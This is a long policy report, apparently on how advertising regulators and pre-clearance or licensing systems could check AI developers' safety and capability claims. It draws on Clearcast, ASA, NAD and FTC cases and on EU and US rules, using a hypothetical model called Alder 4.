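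In paid sessions before clearance, Clearcast and the agency linked the health claim to the government's advice to eat five portions of fruit and vegetables a day. They linked the environmental claim to research comparing the government's recommended diet with the average one, and added on-screen text telling viewers where to find the sources. The environmental claims still drew complaints, which the regulator dismissed.

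A similar revision might change "our safest model yet" to "Alder 4 refused more harmful requests than Alder 3 in our March tests", with a citation of the results, so that readers could check the claim against the evidence.

Clearcast's reviewers read evidence about products but don't test the products themselves. In 2021 they considered more than 28,400 scripts and 57,800 films, and the guide lists 33 people who clear advertisements. That is about 2,600 items per person per year, or around 11 per working day. This pace is manageable when most of the advertisements are for simple products such as sofas and breakfast cereal, but a reviewer could easily spend a week on one item if they had to work through the full test results for a frontier model.

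### Why broadcasters enforce it

Clearcast's influence comes from the licences that commercial channels need from Ofcom, the British communications regulator, since Clearcast itself has no legal power to ban anything. A licence requires that a channel's advertising not mislead, harm or offend. The channel must have documentary evidence for an advertiser's claims before broadcasting them, and Ofcom can punish a channel that repeatedly breaks the advertising code. The largest commercial broadcasters own Clearcast and pay for its basic clearance work, which helps protect their own licences.

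This avoids one fault of the old audits in Gujarat, since the advertiser doesn't choose or pay the checker. But the broadcasters earn money from ads, and Clearcast says it shares their interest in getting ads on air.

Clearance doesn't bind the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), the industry-funded body that rules on complaints and regulates broadcast advertising under contract with Ofcom. According to its *Broadcast Complaint Handling Procedures*, the ASA normally asks the clearance centre and the advertiser to defend an advertisement, and its council then decides whether to uphold the complaint. If it does, Clearcast withdraws its approval and the advertisement comes off air. In exceptional cases the ASA can have channels suspend an advertisement before any ruling.

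Clearcast and the ASA can disagree, as they did over an advertisement for the horror film *Evil Dead Rise*. Clearcast had restricted it to after 9pm, but in November 2023 the ASA upheld eight complaints, ruling that it was too frightening for general audiences even then. The case is an imperfect precedent for AI claims because it concerned distress rather than a disputed factual claim. It also concerned video on demand, where pre-clearance doesn't seem to be a licence requirement, according to Mondaq, although broadcasters had tended to insist on it. Channel 4 apparently let a snack company skip Clearcast for an on-demand campaign, and the ASA ruled against that advertisement too, after a single complaint.

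In 2021 the ASA formally upheld complaints against 24 advertisements that Clearcast had cleared or advised on, or about one for every 2,400 of the 57,800 films submitted. This rate is weak evidence of what pre-clearance achieves. Some of the films were rough cuts or resubmissions, so the number of separate advertisements was lower. Viewers also rarely complain about a false claim if they can't test it. The main problem is that there is no comparison group, so the count can't show how many of the same advertisements would have broken the rules without clearance.

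A better test would compare similar advertisements before and after a change in the rules. Australia made this possible in July 2020, when it stopped requiring approval of mainstream advertisements for non-prescription medicines and relied on stronger penalties instead.

### Online claims have no gatekeeper

Launch posts, system cards, app store listings and most online advertisements don't go through Clearcast. British advertisers don't normally have to clear anything outside broadcasting, though they can ask for advice. An online platform could in principle do what broadcasters do and refuse advertisements whose claims lack evidence. That wouldn't cover the developer's own website, where there is no seller of advertising space to refuse a claim.

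Clearcast's *Compliance checks for non-broadcast ads* describes two optional services. iClear is an AI tool that gives a verdict within minutes. With allClear, a person reviews the ad and decides within three working days, for £350 plus tax. If Clearcast clears the ad and the ASA later investigates it, Clearcast will help defend it.

These services may help a careful company avoid mistakes, but a careless or dishonest one can decline to buy the check or ignore the result. Their price also suggests that the checks are fairly shallow, since the cheapest audit that Brundage and colleagues consider adequate for a frontier developer would cost hundreds of times as much.

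### Gates with the force of law

Rules on advertising medicines are stricter, though they differ in which advertisements need approval. In Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency can require companies to submit advertisements before using them, and generally does so for new active substances. The trade association PAGB also requires its members to submit for approval any consumer advertisements for over-the-counter medicines.

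In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a drug and its label, which lists the uses, doses and risks. Congress lets the FDA require advance approval of prescription drug advertisements only in extraordinary circumstances. Companies send the agency their promotional material when they first use it, and the material must be consistent with the label. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation, points out that premarket approval therefore gives the FDA control over how companies market a drug to patients and doctors.

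In an AI version, a regulator might approve a short statement of what a developer tested and found, then treat any advertisement that went further as misleading. This would require far fewer reviews than clearing every advertisement. But the FDA and a drug company agree in advance on end points, the measurements that will show whether the drug works. Nobody can list all the uses of a general-purpose model in advance, and the AI Now Institute thinks the FDA's approach may suit particular applications better than the models they are built on.

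European food law comes closest to approving claims themselves. Companies may use a health claim only if it appears on an official list, which the European Commission compiles after the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) has assessed the science. In 2012 the Commission adopted a list of 222 general health claims. It set aside around 2,000 claims about plant substances, which were still undecided more than a decade later. A list works tolerably well for vitamin C, which does not change, but a list of approved claims about AI models would go out of date almost at once.

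The EU's AI Act takes a third approach and requires a conformity assessment before a "high-risk" system, such as software that ranks job applicants, goes on sale. The provider signs a declaration that the system conforms and attaches the CE marking, which is also found on toys and electrical goods. For most stand-alone systems, the provider can also do the assessment itself. Some biometric systems need a notified body, an outside assessor designated by a member state, and an AI system inside a medical device usually follows the rules for that device. TÜV Rheinland was acting as a notified body when it approved PIP's quality system.

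So a CE marking on a hiring tool will often rest on the provider's own assessment, although buyers may think an outside body approved the tool. The assessment is relevant to one kind of capability claim, because the instructions for a high-risk system must state its accuracy. A general-purpose model like Alder 4 doesn't need a CE marking merely because someone could build a hiring tool on it.

None of these duties applies yet. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* reports that an amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline for stand-alone systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) explains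 that the delay gives the EU's standards bodies time to publish the technical standards. Checking products in advance is difficult without agreed standards.

### The green-claims proposal

In March 2023 the European Commission proposed a system very close to pre-clearance for environmental claims. A company that wanted to advertise its shampoo bottle as "30% recycled plastic" would first have had to send the claim and its evidence to an independent, accredited verifier and receive a certificate. The Commission's own 2020 study had judged just over half of a sample of environmental claims to be vague, misleading or unfounded.

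Politicians objected to the cost, particularly for the smallest firms. In June 2025, days before the planned final round of negotiations, the Commission announced that it intended to withdraw the proposal, and the talks stopped. This is a discouraging precedent for AI, because verifying that a model's safeguards work is far harder than verifying the share of recycled plastic in a bottle.

A less demanding directive did become law. It has applied since 27 September 2026 and, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke, bans a wide range of greenwashing practices. It also introduced the restrictions on sustainability labels, which apply to the scheme behind a label. Companies can still publish individual claims without prior approval.

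The directive also requires a company that advertises its future environmental performance to publish a detailed plan with measurable targets and have an independent expert check its progress regularly. A similar rule for AI would apply to statements such as "we will test every model before release", which are hard to verify when a company makes them but easy to check later.

### Approving a model is a different decision

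Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes it as a full licensing regime, in which a new regulator in the Commerce Department would have to approve an advanced model before its developer could release it. Independent verification organisations, private bodies that the government licenses to assess developers, would do the evaluating. Under the rival SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would test models themselves.

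Approving a model wouldn't make its developer's claims about it true. If the regulator approved Alder 4, the developer could still advertise that the model "reasons like a scientist" based on a multiple-choice test. A true claim could also be a good reason to refuse approval, for example if a developer accurately claimed that its model was better than any human at breaking into computer networks.

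The two decisions do overlap. A regulator with the power to block a release can demand evidence, and some of that evidence would show whether the developer's public safety claims were true. Approval also lets the developer make a new claim, "federally approved", which many readers would take as a general endorsement. US law restricts this kind of claim for medical devices. Many devices reach the market after a relatively light review called premarket notification, and a manufacturer breaks the law if it uses its compliance to suggest official approval.

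| Gate | Object of the approval | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| UK television advertising | One finished advertisement | Clearcast, on behalf of broadcasters |
| EU health claims for food | A claim that sellers may then use | The European Commission, after advice from EFSA |
| US prescription drugs | The drug and its label | The FDA |
| EU high-risk AI, from December 2027 | An AI system for a particular use | Often the provider itself |
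| MONITOR Act (proposed) | The release of an advanced model | A new federal regulator |

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 asks developers to voluntarily give the government early access to their models, and states that it doesn't authorise compulsory licensing or preclearance. But MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reports that the administration forced Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models. In August, five Democratic senators, including Schiff, called this approach "ad hoc and unpredictable". Hashim and colleagues see the MONITOR Act as effectively formalising what the administration already does.

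The bill's prospects are unclear. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no consensus in Congress on which proposals could become law.

### What a gate for AI safety claims could catch

The best reason to check AI safety claims before publication is that later checks are slow. The ASA's target for a formal investigation of a misleading advertisement is 115 working days, or 23 weeks. By then, a frontier developer may have replaced the model, and customers will already have made their decisions. US law already requires a developer to have evidence for a claim before publishing it, but usually nobody asks to see that evidence until something looks wrong. If claims had to be checked before publication, someone would always ask for the evidence.

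The AI Now Institute argues that the FDA has the most influence over a drug company just before approval, when the company badly wants its drug approved, and that this influence drops sharply once the drug is on sale. Premarket review also requires the manufacturer to show that its product works, whereas in red teaming AI companies largely choose the tests and the measures of success.

A reviewer could catch several faults in the Alder announcement just by reading documents. The reviewer could ask for Wexcombe's report and check whether it supports the impression that the laboratory found nothing dangerous. The reviewer could also check whether the ISO/IEC 27001 certificate has expired or covers only one office, and whether the benchmark result belongs to a different version of the model. Checks like these take hours or days, and they would have kept some of the imaginary products out of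 Energy Star.

The claim "We found no dangerous capability" would be much harder to clear. A reviewer could confirm that the developer ran tests and recorded no alarming result. But judging whether the tests would have found a dangerous capability requires experts from the evaluation field, which has only a few hundred people, and even a limited audit takes them weeks or months. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, thinks outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. Reviewing advertisements would also leave evaluation experts less time to test models.

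Delay can also do harm. If the rule covered every statement about safety, a developer that discovered a dangerous flaw would need permission to warn its customers. A sensible rule would exempt warnings, but developers and regulators would then argue about which statements are warnings. Some developers might respond by publishing less about their tests, or by using phrases like "built with care", which are too vague to check.

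An approved claim about an AI model can become false when the model is updated, whereas a film approved by Clearcast doesn't change. The reviewer could attach an expiry date to the approval or require a new review after any major change to the model. Gottheimer's own bill on models, the American AI Security Act, takes the second approach. It would give the National Security Agency 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension, and require another review after each substantial modification. A developer that made such a modification every month would always be under review. If the government missed its deadline, the bill would let the developer go ahead. If the same provision applied to claims, some statements would count as reviewed without ever having had a complete review.

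The worry about false reassurance is easier to judge with some arithmetic. Suppose that a gate stops a share d of false claims, and that readers who know about the gate rely on published claims more than they did before. Call their reliance r₀ without the gate and r₁ with it. If the harm is proportional to the number of false claims published multiplied by how much readers rely on them, the gate reduces harm only when

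r₁ / r₀ < 1 / (1 − d)

Suppose a check before publication stops 60% of false claims. It still helps unless readers come to rely on published claims 2.5 times as much. If it stops only 10%, it does net harm once reliance rises by more than about 11%. These numbers are invented, and the formula leaves out the benefit of relying more on true claims, but it suggests that a weak check with an impressive name could be worse than none. A document check on safety claims might well be weak, because it would stop careless misstatements but let through most overconfident conclusions. A notice saying "the regulator has checked that these tests took place" would raise reliance less than one saying "approved".

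### Free speech in the United States

A US government agency that wanted to approve AI safety claims in advance would face a constitutional challenge under the First Amendment. The Supreme Court held in 1963 that any system of prior restraint, meaning an official ban on speech before it occurs, carries a heavy presumption against its validity.

Advertising gets less protection. Under the Court's 1980 decision in *Central Hudson*, the government may ban commercial speech that is misleading or concerns something illegal. It may restrict other commercial speech only if the restriction directly advances a substantial government interest and limits no more speech than necessary. The Court also remarked that the traditional rule against prior restraint may not apply to commercial speech, because advertisers have a strong financial motive to keep speaking.

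Lower courts have considered pre-clearance of health claims for dietary supplements. In 1998 a federal appeals court in New York upheld a system that made sellers wait up to 540 days for the FDA's decision. The following year, in *Pearson v. Shalala*, another appeals court ruled that the FDA couldn't reject claims with inconclusive evidence without considering whether a disclaimer would stop them from misleading people. Pre-clearance is therefore not automatically unconstitutional, but a regulator might have to allow a doubtful AI claim with a disclaimer explaining the doubt. For "no dangerous capability found", the disclaimer could describe the limits of the search.

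A lot would depend on which statements count as commercial. A television commercial for Alder 4 clearly does. A technical paper on Alder 4's test results, or an essay by the chief executive about AI risk, may well get full protection, even though both can influence customers. An advertisement can still count as commercial speech if it also discusses public issues. In 1983 the Supreme Court treated a condom manufacturer's pamphlets as commercial speech even though they discussed venereal disease and family planning. A developer's launch post mixes product claims, research findings and opinions about policy, and a court might have to separate them.

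Licensing the model raises a different issue because it restricts the release of a product but leaves the developer free to talk about it. Developers could still object that publishing a model's code or weights is speech. Some US courts have treated source code as speech, but that doesn't settle how they would treat weights.

The government would also have to explain why a less restrictive rule wouldn't be enough, such as one requiring a developer to file its evidence with a regulator on the day it publishes a safety claim, much as drug companies send the FDA their advertisements on first use. This wouldn't stop a false claim from appearing, but the regulator would have the evidence from the first day, and the developer couldn't assemble it after somebody complained.

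## What can bodies that only advise or recommend achieve?

Where claims don't need approval before publication, a developer can still ask for an opinion on a claim before publishing it, and other people can complain about it afterwards. In Britain, the Committee of Advertising Practice (CAP), which writes the CAP Code, runs Copy Advice, which tells advertisers whether a planned advertisement is likely to break the Code. The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) rules on advertisements that have already appeared. In the United States, the National Advertising Division (NAD), part of the non-profit BBB National Programs, reviews published claims and recommends changes.

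None of these bodies can fine anyone. A company breaks no rule by ignoring Copy Advice, but if it defies the ASA or NAD, either body may refer it to a government agency.

### Opinions before publication

Suppose Alder's developer wants to put "our safest model yet" on posters in London. It can send the design to Copy Advice and get a free answer in three to five working days. A reply within 48 hours costs £150, and one within four working hours costs £600. The law firm Lewis Silkin says the team handled more than 4,300 such requests in 2025.

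The advice doesn't bind the advertiser, CAP or the ASA. The developer can ignore a warning, and the ASA can rule against a poster that the Copy Advice team thought acceptable. The team keeps its advice confidential unless the ASA later receives a complaint about the same material. The ASA then learns what the team said, so a developer that went ahead against advice could hardly claim it hadn't been warned.

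Copy Advice is weakest on technical evidence. The ASA warns that the team can't consult outside experts and may be able to give only "a general steer" on complex material. Clearcast, by contrast, sends difficult scientific claims to a consultant. Copy Advice could tell Alder's developer that "safest" needs a comparison with its earlier models, but probably not whether a particular set of red-teaming results supports that comparison.

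### What the ASA can do after publication

Advertisers fund the ASA through a voluntary levy of 0.1% on their spending, or £1 on a £1,000 poster campaign. Media agencies add the levy to their invoices and pass it to separate collecting bodies. Neither those bodies nor the ASA knows which advertisers pay, according to the ASA's *Our funding*. So an advertiser can't threaten to take its money elsewhere, the way a certifier's client can.

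This arrangement is under strain because it relies heavily on spending that goes through agencies. The ASA's *UK advertising leaders set up funding taskforce* acknowledges that the funding model has hardly changed since 1974 and no longer fits the market. Decision Marketing's *Tech giants cough up as ASA seeks funding overhaul* reports that Google and Meta provided interim funding in March 2026. Both companies also build and promote AI models, so the ASA now receives money from known companies whose AI claims it may have to judge. This removes some of the protection that anonymity gave, though it doesn't mean the ASA will favour them.

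The ASA acts on complaints, mostly from the public, and on its own monitoring. In 2025 it resolved more than 40,000 complaints about 25,397 advertisements, and its work led advertisers to amend or remove 22,383 advertisements. The ASA's *2025 complaints and cases in context* reports only 383 formal investigations, about 1.5% of all cases, and 2,794 informal ones.

If the ASA rules against an advertisement outside broadcasting, it asks the advertiser for a written assurance that it will change or withdraw it. An advertiser that refuses may hear from CAP's compliance team, under the ASA's *Compliance Procedures* (2025). The sanctions rely mostly on publicity and on other companies' cooperation:

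- The ASA can name the advertiser on its website and buy search advertisements that draw attention to the breach.
- It can ask search engines and social media companies to take material down.
- CAP can advise media owners to refuse the advertiser space.

These measures cover claims on an advertiser's own website and social media accounts, so they could apply to a launch post that promotes a product. They might affect a large AI developer less than a small shop, because millions of people already use the developer's product and won't look it up before opening it. The ASA would also be in an awkward position if Google broke the Code when promoting its own models, because it would have to ask Google to remove its own advertisements from its search engine.

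Trading Standards, the local authority service that enforces consumer law, backs up these sanctions. A team covering Buckinghamshire and Surrey does this work for the ASA under contract, according to the leaflet *Making ads responsible*. The ASA decides whether to refer an advertiser, but Trading Standards then decides independently whether to investigate, according to the ASA's *Trading Standards referrals*. The advertising codes closely follow consumer law, so a breach of the codes will probably also break the law, according to Mondaq's *Received an adverse ASA decision*. The law firm CMS thinks the ASA's reputation as a "soft" regulator is too simple, partly because the ASA is good at getting media companies to block advertisements.

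### Sixteen thousand advertisements that mention AI

The ASA's *'AI' as a Marketing Term* (2024) examines how companies use "AI" to sell things. From July to September 2024, the ASA's software, which collects more than 3 million online advertisements a month, picked out about 16,000 different paid advertisements relating to AI on social media, in search results and on websites and apps.

Sixty-eight percent of the ads promoted products for businesses, such as accounting and cybersecurity software. Another 13% promoted products that AI had made possible, including chatbots, language tutors and tattoo design tools, and 9% promoted established consumer goods with AI features. The ASA couldn't easily classify the rest. Among the established consumer goods, about 70% of the claims were general, such as "AI-powered", and 30% described specific functions, such as translating phone calls live.

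The study measured how companies use the term. The ASA didn't ask the advertisers for evidence, so the study doesn't show how many of the claims were false. It also covered only paid advertisements, not launch posts or technical reports. None of the examples in the study claims that an AI model is itself safe.

The accompanying advice tells advertisers not to claim that a product uses AI if it doesn't, not to exaggerate what the AI can do, and not to call it better than a non-AI product without good evidence. The ASA's *AI as a marketing term* adds that when a product fails, an advertiser can't blame a third-party developer or say that it doesn't know how to test the technology. A company that sells a homework tutor built on Alder 4 would therefore need its own evidence for "gives accurate answers". The rule makes sense for buyers, but it puts the burden of proof on a company that may know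 much less about the model than Alder's developer.

### How NAD handles a case

The advertising industry set up the National Advertising Division (NAD) in 1971. Companies fund BBB National Programs, which runs NAD, partly through the fees they pay to file challenges. A case begins when a competitor or another outsider files a challenge, or when NAD's staff notice a claim. NAD asks for the advertiser's evidence, then decides what message a reasonable reader would take from the advertisement and whether the evidence supports it. It applies the FTC's reasonable-basis rule and publishes the advertiser's reply with the decision.

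A party that disagrees with an NAD decision can appeal to the National Advertising Review Board. The board ruled on eight appeals in 2025. It upheld NAD's decision in six, upheld it in part in one, and overturned it in one.

Companies take part voluntarily. If one refuses to cooperate or won't follow a recommendation, NAD can refer it to the government, usually the FTC, which doesn't have to act on the referral. The process can take months. In spring 2025 NAD decided Procter & Gamble's case against Rascals, a rival maker of nappies. In August, Procter & Gamble reported that Rascals was still making claims that didn't comply. NAD looked into it and announced on 1 December that it would refer Rascals to the FTC, according to BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Will Refer Rascals to the Federal Trade Commission* (2025).

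BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives these outcomes for the year:

| Outcome | Closed matters |
|---|---|
| Claims supported | 6 |
| Some claims supported, others modified or discontinued | 28 |
| Claims modified or discontinued | 58 |
| Closed administratively | 19 |
| Compliance review, no referral | 20 |
| Compliance review, then referral to government | 4 |
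| Referral to government without a compliance review outcome | 8 |
| Total | 143 |

NAD referred 12 matters to government, about 8% of the total. In 86 of the 92 matters that ended with an outcome on the claims themselves, the advertiser had to change or drop at least some claims. Challengers pick claims they expect to defeat, so this 93% rate can't be applied to American advertisements in general. NAD also didn't judge all of those claims. Simpson Thacher's *The Ad Standard* (2025) reports that half of the ten decisions NAD released in May 2025 ended without a ruling on the merits because the advertiser dropped the claims.

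Competitors started 106 of the National Advertising Division's (NAD) 143 matters in 2025. NAD started 34 through its own monitoring, and public interest groups started the other three. NAD opened its first inquiries involving AI in 2024, according to BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Annual Report 2024* (2025). Four of the 2025 monitoring cases concerned AI, and no competitor brought an AI case that year, according to National Law Review's *NAD Signals Increased Scrutiny of AI Advertising Claims* (2026).

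### Microsoft's productivity figures

Microsoft advertised that 67% of users of Copilot, its AI assistant for office work, "say they are more productive" after six weeks, 70% after ten weeks and 75% after more than ten weeks. The figures came from a survey of 885 business users, who rated on a five-point scale how much they agreed with statements about Copilot's benefits.

In *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025), the National Advertising Division (NAD) reviewed a claim that certain percentages of users say they are more productive after using Copilot for certain periods. NAD didn't dispute that users had given these answers. It objected that the survey measured how productive people felt, while the exact percentages and periods implied a measured gain, even with the word "say" in the claim. People also knew that Copilot was supposed to make them productive, which could have influenced their answers.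 NAD recommended that Microsoft drop the claim or disclose what it was based on.

The upward trend from 67% to 75% may also be misleading because the survey compared people who had used Copilot for different lengths of time, and those who found it useless may have stopped before the tenth week.

During the inquiry Microsoft withdrew five other claims, including one that users finished everyday tasks 29% faster, so NAD never examined them. Microsoft had also advertised that Copilot worked "seamlessly" across a customer's data. NAD asked it to explain the limits of Business Chat, a chatbot that could draft a presentation only as text, which the user then had to copy into PowerPoint.

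NAD sided with Microsoft on another point. The advertisements didn't mention that Copilot could only summarise documents of up to about 80,000 words and rewrite those of up to about 3,000. NAD accepted the company's internal records, which showed that customers rarely reached these limits. That may well be right, but Microsoft had selected the records and no rival was there to question them.

NAD also applied its jurisdiction to online support pages, where many of the claims appeared. It treated the pages as advertising because they belonged to a website that sold Copilot. Its definition of advertising includes paid commercial messages that aim to persuade people of a product's "value or usefulness". Microsoft argued that business buyers could ask questions during a sales process that typically lasted nine months. NAD replied that later explanations can't correct a misleading advertisement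 that drew the buyer in.

### Two baby monitors

In December 2025 NAD announced its decision on the Tiny Traveler, a baby monitor that Horizon Brands advertised as "AI-Powered". Evidence about the monitor's chip supported that description. In the company's internal tests, the monitor detected laughter with about 89% accuracy and crying with about 78%, according to BBB National Programs (2025). NAD found the testing too limited to support the claims as they appeared. The camera also had to be within a certain distance of the baby, with the baby in the frame.

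Horizon Brands' baby monitor has a "Virtual Fence" that alerts parents when a baby moves out of a set area. It was about 90% accurate in testing, and the company advertised such alerts as "ensuring their safety". Kelley Drye's *NAD Examines AI Claims* notes that the National Advertising Division (NAD) seemed concerned that it hadn't seen the test method. NAD recommended dropping language suggesting that the monitor could ensure a baby's safety and let parents "rest easy". The advertisement could be read as a promise that the baby would be safe, although an alert only gives parents information to act on.

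In the other case, announced in March 2026, NAD found that Dorel had supported its claims about CryAssist, a bassinet feature that indicates to parents whether a crying baby "might be" sleepy, fussy, gassy, agitated or hungry. Dorel submitted peer-reviewed research on the model and tests of the finished device, according to BBB National Programs' *Advertising Watchdogs Find Dorel's AI-Related Claims Supported* (2026). Mondaq reports that the model distinguished types of cry with about 92% accuracy, and that it kept this accuracy once built into the bassinet.

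Dorel won and Horizon Brands lost because Dorel had better evidence and claimed less, not because of the difference between 90% and 92%. Dorel's phrase "might be hungry" allowed for mistakes, which Horizon's "ensuring their safety" did not. The 92% figure could still be distorted by labeling mistakes, because somebody had to decide what each recorded baby wanted.

In the Dorel case, NAD set out the evidence it wants for claims about AI: the data used to train the model, tests of its performance on new data, and proof that it works in the product on sale. The same kinds of evidence are relevant to several problems with frontier benchmarks. Asking about training data could expose contamination, and asking about the product on sale could expose a developer that tested one version and released another.

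### Fall detectors

NAD's most detailed review of a safety-related AI product, in August 2026, was of SafelyYou, which sells cameras and software that detect falls in homes for older people. SafelyYou's evidence covered more than 143,000 falls in nearly 500 communities over five years, and included peer-reviewed papers and economic modelling, according to the law firm Kilpatrick in *AI Claims Under the Microscope*. BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Finds Certain SafelyYou Safety AI Claims Supported* (2026) lists the results claim by claim.

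| SafelyYou's claim | NAD's decision |
|---|---|
| Staff get an alert "within seconds" | Supported |
| One false alarm per sensor every two years | Supported |
| 40% fewer falls and 80% fewer related emergency visits "in the senior living communities we serve" | Supported |
| Detects falls with "over 99% accuracy" | Supported, but SafelyYou should disclose that the figure comes from a single study |
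| "Proven to reduce falls, risk, and costs while elevating care" | Modify or discontinue |
| "Industry-leading capabilities and reliability" | Discontinue, because SafelyYou had no reliable comparison with competitors |

The broad "proven" claim failed because the studies showed an association, not a cause. Kelley Drye's *NAD Reminds AI Advertisers* explains that caregivers used information from the system to change how they looked after residents, and the studies didn't separate the effect of those changes from the effect of the AI. SafelyYou itself reported that "no causal attribution" was possible.

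It is harder to see why the 40% claim survived, since the full version also used "proven". Kilpatrick thinks it passed because SafelyYou limited it to communities that use the product. Readers learn from that limit where falls declined, but not why. A buyer could still easily conclude that the software would cut falls by 40% in another home, which is the causal conclusion NAD rejected in the broader claim.

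The accuracy claim also needs more explanation than the name of a study. Falls are rare, so a camera that never raised an alarm would be right in more than 99% of the minutes it watched. A buyer would want to know what share of falls the system misses and how many false alarms it raises. SafelyYou gives the false alarm figure in a separate claim.

The difference between association and cause matters for frontier models too. If Alder's developer adds a safeguard and then sees fewer dangerous requests, the drop doesn't prove that the safeguard caused it, because some users may have moved to another model. NAD often expects evidence for health and safety claims to include sound testing with sufficient controls.

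Kami Vision, which sold a rival fall detector for the home, avoided such scrutiny. It had advertised "99% accuracy, meaning no more false alerts", though even a 99% accurate detector makes some mistakes. Elsewhere it claimed 99.5%. *NAD Continues To Scrutinize AI Claims* (Mon, 2026) reports that when NAD asked about these claims, the company replied that it had stopped making them and no longer marketed the system. NAD closed the case in May 2026 without judging the evidence. *In National Advertising Division Inquiry, Kami Vision Voluntarily Discontinues Claims* (BBB National Programs, 2026) explains that NAD treats claims dropped voluntarily as if it had recommended dropping them. This removes doubtful claims quickly, but people who already own the detector don't find out how well it works.

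### No ruling on a frontier developer's safety claim

Neither NAD nor the ASA seems to have published a ruling on whether a frontier developer's claim about the safety of its model was true. NAD's full list of 2025 cases includes some involving Microsoft and Apple, but they concerned productivity and the availability of features. An earlier NAD inquiry concerned a video demonstrating Google's Gemini, and Google then unlisted the video.

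The ASA has ruled against an AI product's advertisement for making medical claims without the required authorisation and discouraging essential treatment. It has also ruled against advertisements for apps with AI characters for objectifying women. Its article *Regulating the Illusion of Intelligence in Ads* stresses that the CAP Code covers advertisements, not the products themselves. If Alder 4 gave someone dangerous instructions, the ASA couldn't rule on the model's behaviour, but it could consider whether an advertisement had promised that the model wouldn't do this.

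Someone may have complained even though there is no published ruling. The ASA settles most complaints without a formal investigation, so it could have dealt with one informally.

NAD relies heavily on competitors to bring challenges, and AI companies haven't used it to challenge each other's safety claims. Telephone companies use it often. The 2025 list contains eight matters that AT&T brought against T-Mobile, including follow-ups on compliance. Rivals will also challenge each other over safety if they see a reason to. In a dispute between the baby monitor makers Owlet and Nanit, Nanit dropped the claim that its product had "saved our baby's life a number of times", according to BBB National Programs.

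AI developers may have several reasons not to challenge each other's safety claims at NAD. A company that disputes a rival's claim of "no dangerous capability found" invites the same questions about its own testing. It also can't easily prove its case, because it can test only the public version of the rival's model, with safeguards on. And NAD forbids companies to use its press releases in their advertising, which makes winning less valuable. These reasons are guesses, but they are consistent with the absence of challenges.

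Rivals' reluctance can't fully explain the gap, because NAD can open a case on its own. Among other things, it looks for claims that raise new issues or that consumers can't check for themselves, and frontier safety claims fit both descriptions well. Limited capacity may be part of the reason. NAD closed 34 monitoring matters in 2025 across all American advertising, while the ASA found 16,000 AI-related advertisements in Britain in three months. Safety claims also often appear in technical reports, policy papers and speeches, which might not count as advertising.

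### How much a recommendation can change

Large companies do follow NAD's recommendations, even when they disagree with them. Microsoft did so in the Copilot case. The National Advertising Division (2025) held Apple's AI claims to the same standards as claims about any other product. Apple had placed an "Available Now" banner above descriptions of AI features that it released in stages over about six months, and NAD found that footnotes didn't correct the impression that the features were already available. According to BBB National Programs, Apple disputed some of the findings but agreed to comply, and it permanently withdrew a video of a more personal version of its assistant, Siri.

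Plaintiffs can cite a finding even if it has no legal force. Customers sued Apple over the same marketing, and their lawyers quoted NAD's findings in an amended complaint. In May 2026 Apple agreed to pay $250 million without admitting wrongdoing, according to Loeb & Loeb's *When AI Marketing Gets Ahead of AI Engineering* (2026). The lawsuit began about a month before NAD announced its decision, so NAD didn't cause it, and no court decided whether NAD's findings were right. But the case gives companies a reason to take NAD seriously. It may also give them a reason to drop a claim early, as Kami Vision did, or to refuse to take part, since anything they concede could help someone sue them.

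NAD could probably improve the Alder announcement. It might recommend changing "We found no dangerous capability" to "We found no dangerous capability in three weeks of testing, with these methods", much as it asked SafelyYou to mention its single study. It has accepted companies' own tests where a new technology has no standard ones, so the developer wouldn't have to rely on a public benchmark. NAD's lawyers are good at checking whether a test supports a claim, which takes far less time than repeating the test.

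Advisory bodies would have trouble finding out what a developer had left out. NAD can't force a company to hand over documents or question its staff. In a competitor's case, the rival may supply contrary evidence, but in a monitoring case NAD sees mainly what the advertiser submits. Kilpatrick takes the SafelyYou decision as proof that NAD investigates thoroughly even without a challenger. NAD clearly read the evidence closely, but the most damaging sentence came from a report that SafelyYou itself submitted. A developer that ran ten tests and submitted only the best one might well pass NAD's review.

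How quickly NAD decides a case depends on the complexity of the claim. NAD aims to decide cases on its fast track, SWIFT, within 20 business days, but SWIFT takes only simple disputes, and a dispute over dangerous capabilities would be unlikely to qualify. Microsoft launched Copilot for business customers in November 2023, and NAD closed its case about Copilot in May 2025. A frontier developer could release several models in that time, and might by then be willing to withdraw a claim about the oldest one.

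## How well does enforcement after publication work?

The National Advertising Division (NAD) usually refers companies that ignore it to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can demand documents and obtain orders that bind a company for 20 years. The FTC has used these powers against several sellers of AI products. The public record is detailed enough to trace its case against Workado, an Arizona software company, from the first advertisement to the final order.

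### Workado's 98% detector

By November 2022, Workado, then called Content at Scale AI, was letting people paste text into its website to check whether a person or a chatbot had written it. In advertisements, the company claimed that the tool was 98% (sometimes 98.3%) accurate on text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard, and that it had been trained on blog posts, essays and Wikipedia entries. From September 2023 to August 2024, the company sold unlimited use for $49 a month.

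According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Workado hadn't built or trained the model behind the tool. Students in Norway had made it for an undergraduate thesis and put it online for anyone to use. They had trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and named it an academic detector. The 98.3% figure came from their tests on academic text. The students also published results for non-academic text, on which the model's best accuracy was 74.5% and it caught only 53.2% of the AI-written passages.

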